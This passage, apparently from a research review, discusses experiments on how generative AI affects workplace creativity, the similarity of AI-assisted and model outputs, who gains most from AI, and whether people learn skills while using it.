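| Usefulness of the answer | 2.87 | 3.15 | 0.33 |

The supervisors' ratings show a very large effect for one week, but they may partly reflect faster or more polished work, which a busy manager could easily mistake for creativity. The effects on the written answers are close to the gain that AI gave individuals at P&G and are probably a better guide. But employees with ChatGPT may have used it to write those answers, so the grades may reflect the model's ideas as much as their own.

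After Sun and colleagues controlled for employees' past performance, motivation and kind of work, the effect on novelty was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the effect on usefulness was not significant. They did not preregister their analysis plan, so a result this close to the threshold calls for caution.

### Planning and checking one's own thinking

The study's main contribution is evidence on who benefits. Sun and colleagues asked employees about their metacognitive strategies, meaning how far they plan a task, check whether their approach is working and change it when it isn't. The idea is that someone who notices a gap in their own knowledge can ask ChatGPT a precise question, while someone who doesn't may accept whatever it gives them.

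They also asked about what they call cognitive job resources, such as access to useful information and the freedom to switch between hard and easy tasks or take a mental break. In their theory, ChatGPT makes people more creative by giving them more of these resources. Planning and checking affect how much ChatGPT increases these resources.

ChatGPT raised resources by 1.01 points among employees who scored one standard deviation above average on planning and checking. Among those one standard deviation below average, the increase was 0.26 points and not statistically significant. Each extra point of resources went with about 0.23 extra points of creativity in supervisors' ratings. Multiplying the gains in resources by this figure gives a creativity gain of 0.23 points for the first group and 0.06 for the second.

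The difference of 0.17 points is statistically significant but small compared with ChatGPT's total effect on the supervisors' ratings, which was 0.84 points with similar controls. Most of that gain did not come through resources. The evidence suggests that one route to greater creativity works better for people who plan and check, but those who rarely do may still gain from AI.

The evidence for this route also has two problems. First, employees described their planning, checking and resources in the same survey at the end of the week, so someone who tends to give favourable answers may score highly on all three. A good week with ChatGPT could also have made people feel they had planned well, although the average planning score was almost the same with and without ChatGPT. Second, Sun and colleagues randomised only ChatGPT, not resources or planning habits, so something else about careful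 planners, such as education or the type of project, could explain why they benefited more.

Sun and colleagues recommend that firms invest in metacognitive training, citing earlier research in which 2.5 hours of it improved people's metacognitive abilities. Their experiment did not test such training. A direct test would give everyone the same AI tool and train a randomly chosen half in planning and checking.

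### Giving AI the routine part of a sales call

In the experiments at P&G, BCG and the Chinese firm, people could ask AI for ideas. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied a different arrangement at a telemarketing firm that sold credit cards. An AI chatbot did the repetitive first part of the job, following a script to find customers who might be interested. A human agent then took over to persuade the customer and answer questions. The chatbot did not suggest any of the answers, and it need not have been generative AI.

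The experiment covered 40 agents and 3,144 calls, according to Temple University's summary of the paper. The researchers measured creativity by how many questions agents answered that their script did not cover, and agents who worked after the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many. Credit card sales almost doubled according to this summary, but more than doubled according to a second one (Temple University, 2025).

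Skilled agents gained the most. In interviews after the experiment, they said they used the more demanding conversations to write new sales scripts, while beginners felt overwhelmed. The experiment covered many calls but only 40 agents, so comparing the better and weaker halves means comparing groups of about 20 people.

The agents may have answered more unscripted questions partly because customers asked more of them. The chatbot had already filtered out people with no interest, and those who remained probably had more to ask. This would still help the firm, because skilled staff would spend their time where their skill matters, but it would not necessarily mean that agents had become better at answering a given question.

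An answer outside the script is also only modestly novel. The new scripts that skilled agents wrote are closer to innovations because other people can reuse them, but the evidence for them comes from interviews.

### Type of task, order of work and manner of use

In the BCG experiment, AI raised grades on the analytical questions in the shoe task, such as dividing the footwear market into groups of customers, as well as on the creative ones. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that AI helps with creative tasks and harms analytical ones. The brand task was harder for AI because it had one right answer and the obvious evidence pointed away from it, whereas the shoe task had many acceptable answers and a model with broad but shallow knowledge could supply several.

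Developing an innovation involves both kinds of task. A team needs many possible ideas, then has to find out which would fail, often from a detail such as a supplier's limits or a complaint in an interview. At P&G, AI raised the quality of ideas, but people using it were worse at choosing their best one. At BCG, people with AI produced better product concepts but worse advice. A company could let staff generate ideas with AI and then have colleagues choose among them without it. Pairs without AI were the best at choosing their own ideas, but none of the experiments tested this division of labour.

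Jia and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the four that is mainly about the order in which AI and people work. *Unleashing Employee Creativity*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a sequence in which AI handles the repetitive, well-defined part of the work and people then do the problem-solving. The benefit comes from the time and attention this frees. This resembles part of Sun and colleagues' theory, in which AI lets employees hand over routine work and save their effort for harder problems.

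At P&G and BCG, AI could contribute directly to the creative part of the work, so another question is whether people should write down their own ideas before they open the tool. Starting with the model's suggestions may narrow what someone considers, but a person who starts alone may miss an approach from an unfamiliar field. None of the four experiments randomly varied this order. The P&G participants chose for themselves how much of the AI's text to keep, so comparing those who kept most of it with those who kept none would not settle the question.

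The evidence on training people to write prompts is mixed. At BCG, the prompting overview raised grades in the shoe task by a further 0.18 points, a small but statistically significant gain. At P&G, only 38% of the people with AI used the prompts the researchers had recommended, and those who ignored them did just as well. The failure in the brand task suggests that people also need to learn when to distrust an answer, which is closer to the checking habits that Sun and colleagues studied.

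According to *Why human-machine teams need deliberate design to be creative* (2026), an article from the business school IMD, the joint creativity of people and AI typically stagnates over repeated sessions unless organisations guide people to develop ideas together with the AI. The P&G and BCG experiments could not have detected this, because participants worked with the tool in a single session.

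### From a good grade to an adopted innovation

A grade is a judge's prediction of whether an idea would work. Judges with industry experience can make useful predictions, and P&G uses similar criteria to assess ideas. But such grades can mislead. In the brand task at BCG, where the researchers knew the right answer, the groups with more coherent reports were wrong more often. Nobody knows whether a new razor will succeed until people can buy it, so if AI makes weak ideas sound convincing, the judges' grades will overstate its benefit.

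Judges also can't check an idea against everything that came before, so their novelty ratings depend on what they know. A proposal for a shoe may seem original to a grader who has never heard of a similar product that failed ten years ago. In the GitHub study, researchers could at least check whether a pair of libraries had appeared earlier in the data.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the best P&G ideas were good enough to enter the company's real development process. But their results compare the groups' grades, not how many ideas the company went on to develop, launch or sell. Before a proposal becomes a product, it must pass tests and compete for budgets and managers' limited time. If every team submits a long and competent proposal, managers may take longer to find the few worth funding. The experiment could not show this, because P&G chose the best proposals separately within each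 group.

Jia and colleagues come closer to a real outcome because they measure whether customers took the credit card. But the card was an existing product, so the customers' decisions are evidence about persuasion, not about new products.

Measuring AI's effect on adopted innovations would require much larger experiments. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposals eventually reaches the shops and that AI raises this to 1.5 in 100, which would be a large gain. Researchers would need about 7,700 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The P&G experiment had 550 proposals in total.

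## Online experiments and the similarity of AI-assisted work

The company experiments graded ideas but did not measure how similar people's ideas were to each other. The best-known evidence on that question comes from an online short-story experiment, which the GitHub study cites as earlier evidence that AI makes individuals more innovative. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and randomly chose who could get story ideas from AI.

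This was a randomised experiment but not a field experiment. Doshi and Hauser did not select participants for their writing skills, and nobody's job or income depended on the stories.

### Eight sentences about an adventure

Each of 293 writers wrote a story of exactly eight sentences for teenagers and young adults. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups and to one of three topics: an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The first group wrote without AI, the second could click a button to get one idea from GPT-4, and the third could get up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence story summary that writers could read but not copy and paste. Writers couldn't write their own prompts. Every click sent GPT-4 the same request for a summary on the assigned topic.

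Another 600 people then rated the stories on scales from 1 to 9, before learning whether the writer had been offered AI ideas. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well the story suited its audience, whether it could grow into a complete book and how likely a publisher would be to take it on. Each story received about 12 sets of ratings.

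| | No AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Writers who asked for an idea | none | 82 | 93 |
| Novelty, compared with no AI | | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with no AI | | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The average novelty score without AI was about 3.8, so a gain of 8.1% is only about 0.3 points. Readers also found stories by writers with access to five ideas better written and more enjoyable, but no funnier. Writers rated their own stories about the same with and without AI.

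Before the task, the writers took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. AI ideas made little difference to the stories of people who scored high on this test. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, bringing their stories level with those of the high scorers. On GitHub, by contrast, experienced developers gained the most, although a word test and years of programming measure very different things.

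To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Zhou and Lee used to compare pictures. They compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Stories by writers with access to AI were closer to their group's average. The increase in similarity was small, about a tenth of the gap between the least and most typical stories written without AI.

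This is probably because writers stayed close to the idea they were shown. On the same 100-point scale, their stories were about 4 points closer to that idea than unassisted stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. If GPT-4's ideas for jungle adventures resemble one another more than people's own ideas do, stories that stay close to them will also be more alike. Better writing may also have made the stories more similar, because embeddings reflect style as well as plot and polished stories may have similar styles.

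Readers could easily rate a story as novel even if it resembled many others, because each reader saw only two stories on each topic and had little chance of noticing a recurring twist.

### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, a situation such as overfishing in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. A writer whose stories get better ratings with AI has a reason to keep using it, but if every writer does the same, readers get a narrower range of stories.

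Whether AI leaves writers better off as a group depends on how much each user lowers the value of the others' stories. Suppose, for example, that 100 writers compete for the same readers and that using AI raises the value of a writer's own stories by 0.3 points. Suppose also that each writer who uses AI makes the market slightly more monotonous, which lowers the value of every other writer's stories by 0.005 points. Each writer is then better off using AI, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, each gains 0.3 points and loses 99 × 0.005 = 0.495, a net loss of about 0.2. If the loss per user were 0.002 instead, each would lose about 0.2 in total and still come out about 0.1 ahead.

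Doshi and Hauser's experiment measured the gain to individual writers but not the loss to everyone else. It did not test whether readers would mind reading dozens of similar stories, and writers could not react to one another. In a real market, unusual work becomes more valuable when similar work is common, so some people have a reason to move away from what AI tends to produce. Illustrators on Pixiv did this when they avoided the tags that AI pictures used. The dilemma is plausible, but how bad it gets depends on how much readers dislike repetition and how quickly writers respond.

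### Nineteen studies together

Since then, researchers have made similar comparisons with other tools and tasks. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Most of these studies used text-based tools. The 19 studies produced 61 estimates, often several from the same study, so de Rooij and Biskjaer used a statistical model that does not treat the estimates as independent.

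They found that work done with AI was more alike across people, by an average of 0.334 standard deviations according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held when they varied the analysis, and they found no sign that it came from journals preferring to publish positive results.

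The effect was strongest when people had to propose solutions to a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, gives the example of improving public transport. The effect was weaker on very open tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. A company looking for new products usually starts from a defined problem, so this is a concern for the kind of idea generation that P&G and BCG tested.

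De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked separately at studies of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Diversity fell there too, by a small but statistically significant amount, though before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments. In a few other studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider both findings tentative because each rests on few studies.

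### Working with a person instead of AI

These studies compare people who have AI with people who work alone, but many people without AI could ask a colleague. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* randomly assigned participants to 68 pairs of people or 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. Each pair thought up unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, and the partners took turns going first.

People working with GPT-4o produced ideas that were no more original or diverse than those of two people working together. GPT-4o's apparent advantage came mainly from its longer answers. People who worked with it also gave less creative answers of their own than people with a human partner, and the human pairs' advantage grew over time.

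PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a similar experiment with 202 university students in Germany, who worked with another student, with Google or with ChatGPT. The pairs were more original than the students who used ChatGPT.

Both results are consistent with Doshi and Hauser, whose comparison group had no help, because AI can be better than no partner and still be worse than a good human one. At P&G, one employee with AI did about as well as two without it. But judges there graded the overall quality of business proposals, and AI's long answers may have been an advantage.

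### Would different models produce different ideas?

Everyone in Doshi and Hauser's experiment who used AI got ideas from the same model, so the similarity might disappear if people used different ones. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) tested this by giving creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. The first test asked for creative uses of common objects, such as a fork or a hammer. The second gave a starting word and asked for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next word that came to mind. The third, which Doshi and Hauser also used, asked for ten unrelated words.

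For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept seven models, each from a different company, so that several versions of the same model would not exaggerate the similarity. In the table, originality scores are higher when the answers are further from the prompt or from one another. The last two columns show the average distance between the answers of different models and between those of different people.

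| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of objects | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A typical model was about as original as a typical person, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's. On the first test, this difference in similarity was more than two standard deviations. It shrank but did not disappear when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers, so similar phrasing cannot be the whole explanation. Five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another almost as much as models from unrelated companies (0.441 against 0.445). Wenger and Kenett drew the same conclusion in the published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

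The models may also be getting more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared models from different companies that came out at about the same time. On the test of unusual uses, the average distance between them fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

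Patel and colleagues did not control for answer length, which can affect such scores. In Wenger and Kenett's study, a prompt that produced longer answers reduced the distance between models by about 0.03. A difference that large would explain only part of a fall of 0.10, but it is more than the whole change on the real requests. Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. It is better evidence that models from different companies have remained alike than that they are rapidly converging.

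These two studies also compare models with each other. A person can reject a suggestion, combine it with a memory or misread it productively, so people who use AI will differ more than the models do. Neither study tested whether stories become more varied when each writer uses a different model.

### What counts as similar

Similarity scores can be misleading without a sensible comparison. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because different models' answers to the same request had very similar embeddings. They compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is far too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

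Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short metaphors about time. Such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues had treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas also scored that high.

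Some convergence remains. About 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues never measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. A river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it very often too.

This criticism weakens the experiments on people much less. Doshi and Hauser compared AI-assisted stories with unaided ones on the same topics, and the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled also included a group that worked without AI. Wenger and Kenett asked people and models the same questions. The criticism does show why a similarity score means little by itself. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by people who had not seen an AI idea still scored about 83 out of 100 for similarity to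 an AI idea.

### How similarity and new combinations can rise together

In the preprint of the GitHub study, Daniotti and colleagues interpreted the rise they found in combinations new to the world as contradicting Doshi and Hauser's claim that AI reduces collective diversity. But new combinations and collective diversity are different things. A few unusual cases can raise the number of new combinations, while average similarity depends mostly on what the majority does.

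In an example with invented numbers, ten programmers each write one program, first without AI and then with it. Each program uses one combination of libraries.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that use the most popular combination | 2 | 6 |
| Programs that use other familiar combinations, all different | 7 | 1 |
| Programs that use combinations new to the world, all different | 1 | 3 |
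| Pairs of programs that use the same combination | 1 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| Different combinations in use | 9 | 5 |

The number of combinations new to the world rises from one to three, but the chance that two randomly chosen programs use the same combination also rises, from 2% to 33%. AI leads most of the group to the same familiar choice and a few people to combinations nobody had tried. A study like Doshi and Hauser's would correctly report a loss of diversity, and one like the GitHub study would correctly report a gain in novelty.

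If AI also increases output, the number of new ideas can rise without this split between a conforming majority and an adventurous minority. On the art website, AI users found more new ideas only because they made more pictures, and making more pictures in this way does not make the average one less typical of the rest.

Language models produce roughly this pattern of one dominant idea and many rare ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river, but there were 37 different comparisons, including a glacier and a calligrapher. The river's share rose to 85% among answers that gave only one metaphor, and 26 of the comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several. A user who takes the first suggestion will usually get the river, while one who asks for a list and picks from the end may get something unusual.

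Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, theorises that similarity might even lead to new combinations. Language models favour probable wording and people tend to accept fluent answers, so work within a field becomes more alike. But standardised work is easier for outsiders to understand and reuse. In one of Ghafouri's examples, an architect in Seoul can borrow a support system from a Berlin design because the two designs now share a style. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first and that new combinations across fields will then rise, but only if people actively select and rework AI output.

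Software libraries fit the first part of this argument well, since they are standard parts that programmers can easily combine. New combinations are also concentrated among experienced developers, which fits the condition that people must select and rework AI's output, although this has other possible explanations. The theory rests mainly on historical parallels, such as the printing press, which standardised texts before the Scientific Revolution. So far there is no evidence that the later rise follows from the earlier fall. Among scientists who use AI of any kind, individual output has risen while the range of topics has narrowed, and the narrowing might continue.

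### Can people get the diversity back?

The loss of diversity in these findings may come from using AI in a uniform way. Doshi and Hauser's design gives this explanation some support, because every idea in their experiment came from the same model and, on each topic, the same prompt. Participants could not write their own prompts, for example to ask for a jungle story from a parrot's point of view. People who can do so may get more varied ideas than the experiment suggests, or they may all type something close to the standard prompt.

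Changing the prompt helps. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model to avoid clichés, to write as a poet known for startling images, or to think of what most models would say and then do something else. Each gave more varied answers than the plain request in at least 80% of comparisons. Among answers that a language model could assign to a single idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts.

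But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so part of the gain may be different wording of the same ideas. The prompts also did more to vary each model's answers than to make the models differ from one another. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check the quality of the more varied answers.

Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the best score, which raised the average distance between their answers from 0.459 to 0.576. The average for people was 0.738, so this prompt, the strongest, closed about 42% of the gap. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving models away from their default answers in any direction, which doesn't necessarily make the answers better. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett also tried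 making the models choose words more randomly, but this produced nonsense.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) supports a second approach, which is to give different users AI assistants with different characters. This addresses the weakness in Doshi and Hauser's design more directly than a better prompt does, because a single prompt, however inventive, still gives everyone ideas from the same source.

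The evidence gives more reason to vary the instructions than to switch to a different company's model. If unrelated models differ from one another about as little as versions of Llama do, a team whose members each use a different one will gain little variety. Mixing models may still be worth trying because it takes so little effort.

How similar AI-assisted work becomes also depends on how people use the tool. The paper on personas cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people used AI either to write advertisements or to review their own drafts. Both uses improved the advertisements but also made them more similar, by 60% when AI was the writer and 32% when it was the reviewer. Starting from your own draft seems to preserve more of the differences between people, though not all of them.

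If homogenisation really is a social dilemma, none of these remedies will spread by itself, because a writer who spends an extra hour making their work different puts in all the effort but gets only part of the benefit. Companies that run AI tools can get around this by building varied prompts into the product, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, so that users don't have to do anything. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) proposes a related change to the interface, which shows people the consensus among AI answers so that they can avoid it.

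The other way is to reward people for being different. Doshi and Hauser offered no payment for good stories and suggested that later studies could pay for novelty. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) takes up this idea by varying the incentive for diversity while people freely prompt the AI, edit its text and decide what to keep. This is closer to real work than pressing a button that returns one fixed kind of idea. Paying only for the best entry encourages everyone to submit the same good answer. If the contest also rewards entries for differing from the others, people have a reason to ignore the AI's first suggestion.

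Most of this research assumes that a person directs the work and AI makes suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI systems can now do much of the work, passing a text from one automated step to the next. A person might then contribute only an opening idea or a final edit, and later AI steps could make an unusual idea more conventional before anyone reads the text. Personas and better prompts vary AI's suggestions, but in such a chain diversity also depends on when the person contributes and how much of their contribution survives.

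## Experience, lasting skill and who gains

How much a person adds to AI-assisted work depends partly on what they already know, but researchers disagree about whether knowing more makes AI more useful. On GitHub, output and new combinations of libraries rose with AI use almost only among experienced developers. In other settings, less creative or less active people often gained the most. It is also unclear whether people who use AI to work in a new field learn anything about it, and measures of new combinations count the work whether or not they do.

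### Who gained in each study

| Study | Task | Tool | Measure | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Open-source Python | Any AI that writes code | Commits and new combinations | Senior-level developers |
| Ye | Companies' open-source projects | Copilot, inferred from programming languages | Chance of contributing code | Seniors, by a small margin |
| Ye | New projects | Copilot, inferred from programming languages | Novelty of the project | Juniors |
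| Hoffmann and colleagues | Open-source maintenance | Copilot | Shift towards coding and new activities | Developers of lower measured ability |
| Demirer and colleagues | Projects on GitHub | Agents that a developer supervises | Percentage rise in commits | The least active developers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pictures on an art website | Text-to-image programs | Number of pictures | Artists who had explored little before |
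| Doshi and Hauser | Eight-sentence stories | Story ideas from GPT-4 | Readers' ratings | Less creative writers |
| Jia and colleagues | Selling credit cards by phone | Chatbot that opened the call | Unscripted answers and sales | Skilled agents |
| Sun and colleagues | A week of ordinary office work | ChatGPT | Supervisors' ratings, through better access to resources | People who plan and check their work |

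"Experience" means something different in nearly every row of the table. A developer with an old GitHub account and few recent commits would count as experienced in Daniotti and colleagues' data but as less active in Demirer and colleagues', so the two results need not conflict. The quality of the method doesn't settle who gains more either, because the experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Jia and colleagues were both randomised and point in opposite directions.

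In other work, including call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, less experienced or lower-skilled people tended to gain most from AI, according to Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They also cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers with Copilot finished a set task 55.5% faster and novices benefited more. The exception they list is an experiment by Otis and colleagues with small business owners in Kenya, in which advice from GPT-4 improved the results of owners who were already performing well and worsened the results of the others.

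### Why the results differ

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and catch its mistakes. They did not measure either ability, but the Kenyan result fits. A shop owner who follows bad advice may find out only after it has cost money, so owners who can recognise it beforehand have a large advantage. If this is the main explanation, the advantage of experience should shrink as models make fewer mistakes. Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers gained most from recent agents, which is consistent with that, though less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled.

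Another possibility is that short tasks have a ceiling. Suppose anyone using AI scores about 9 out of 10 on a task. A beginner who would have scored 4 without it gains 5 points, while an expert who would have scored 8 gains only 1. Something similar may have happened with the short stories, where AI ideas brought the less creative writers level with the more creative ones. The limit may have been the ideas, which came from the same model for everyone. It was not the rating scale, because the average novelty score without AI was only about 3.8 out of 9.

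GitHub has no such limit, because a developer who saves an hour can always start something else. This helps explain why experts can gain there when they gain little in a short experiment. It doesn't explain why beginners showed no significant gain, since they had no limit either.

Percentage gains can also overstate how much the least active people benefit. The 217% rise among Demirer and colleagues' least active developers would mean about 2 extra commits a week for someone who had made 1, while the 62% rise among the most active would mean about 12 for someone who had made 20. The GitHub study of library combinations instead understates the gains of people who do little, because it adds 1 to every count.

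Studies of access and studies of use also compare different people. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned access to AI ideas, so their results include people who would never have sought them out. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's quarters of heavier and lighter AI use. Someone who joined GitHub in 2023 and used AI from the first day has no quarters without it, so the estimate for beginners depends on smaller changes in their AI share. Some of those changes are only classifier noise, which is probably greater for people who write little code, so it could hide a real gain among beginners.

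Finally, years on GitHub are a poor measure of skill. Random errors, such as counting a veteran with a new account as a beginner, are unlikely to have created the gap, because they would make the two groups look more alike. But a systematic difference between the groups could explain it. People still active after ten years are the ones who stayed, whereas new accounts include students trying out programming for a term. Long-standing users may gain more because they are more committed to their projects rather than because they know more.

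These measurement problems probably account for part of the gap on GitHub, but nobody has shown how much. They don't explain why skilled sales agents gained more in a randomised experiment. The best test would be to give the same tool to randomly chosen beginners and experts for months of open-ended work.

### Consultants doing data scientists' work

If AI lets people work in fields they don't know, experience may matter less, at least while they have the tool. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested this with 573 consultants at BCG, most of whom had no coding experience or knew only the basics. A randomly chosen group got access to ChatGPT with GPT-4 and about 20 minutes of training in it. The others got similar training in Google, Stack Overflow and other resources that data scientists use.

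Each consultant received two of three 90-minute tasks:

- write Python code to clean and merge two sets of customer data
- judge the statistical analyses that an AI might suggest for predicting who takes out a mortgage
- build a model to predict international football results and assess how far an investor could rely on it

BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would help but give a wrong answer on its own. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

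The table shows how many points below the data scientists' average each group scored. The figures come from *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, and cover the 487 consultants who finished both of their tasks. Competent coders are people who said before the experiment that they were comfortable with coding.

| Task | Everyone, no ChatGPT | Everyone, with ChatGPT | Competent coders, no ChatGPT | Competent coders, with ChatGPT |
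|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | −56 | −5 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | −21 | −5 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | −47 | −20 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 49, 20 and 17 points. In the earlier version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with ChatGPT did as well as the data scientists on the coding task, because the difference was within the margin of error. In the newer version, they reject the hypothesis that the consultants matched the data scientists.

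The results for competent coders give some support to the idea of a ceiling. On statistics, they started closest to the data scientists and gained 16 points, compared with 20 for everyone. On prediction, where coding skill had given no advantage without ChatGPT, they gained 27 points, compared with 17 for everyone. On coding, the gains were nearly the same (51 and 49). The groups are small, so these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that people with some background gain more from AI when they have room to improve.

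After the tasks, all the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row and how to filter rows of data in Python. Those who had used ChatGPT for the tasks did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

The ChatGPT group may still have learned something. The comparison group had also spent about three hours on data science, with other training and a web search, so the result shows only that working with ChatGPT taught people no more than those activities did. Five questions can also miss small differences, and people usually need repeated practice to acquire a skill.

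After using GPT-4, the consultants were also worse at judging what AI can do. Wiles and colleagues asked them how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. For the four problems it could not solve, people who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not. Someone working in an unfamiliar field therefore knows too little to check the answer and also trusts the tool too much.

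This affects how to read the GitHub results. A consultant who used a data-cleaning library and a prediction library together for the first time in this experiment would have made a combination new to the person. The count would be the same whether the consultant had learned both libraries or could use neither without ChatGPT.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin tested learning more directly in an experiment linked to Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran.

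A random half of the programmers had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

According to Anthropic's own summary, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67% (p = 0.01). People with AI finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, which Daniotti and colleagues suggest is the skill that gives experienced developers their advantage.

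Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people learn from their mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so programmers had to learn how it works to fix them. The experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from AI access, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

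Participants with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, so years of programming apparently don't protect people from learning less about a library that is new to them. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they used it.

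| How people used AI | People | Average time in minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the coding over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
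| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows scored about 33% on average, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%. The two people with the highest scores also had AI write code but, unlike the low scorers, asked follow-up questions about it. Retyping AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code rather than from spending longer on it.

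These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Programmers who ask about concepts may be better learners who would have scored above 67% without AI. In that case, using AI lowered even their scores. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not establish that the way people used AI caused the difference in scores.

Larger experiments show a similar split. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved immediate performance, but participants did about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

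Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Those with access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of this gain remained a week later. Again, the people who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used AI to generate text lost their gains without it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to ask for explanations or solutions in any of these studies, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who asks for each.

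Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the group with AI would have caught up after a month of using Trio. The programmers also didn't need to know the library for their jobs, and they were told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged some to delegate to the AI. But many employees work under similar time pressure.

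### Doing another occupation's work

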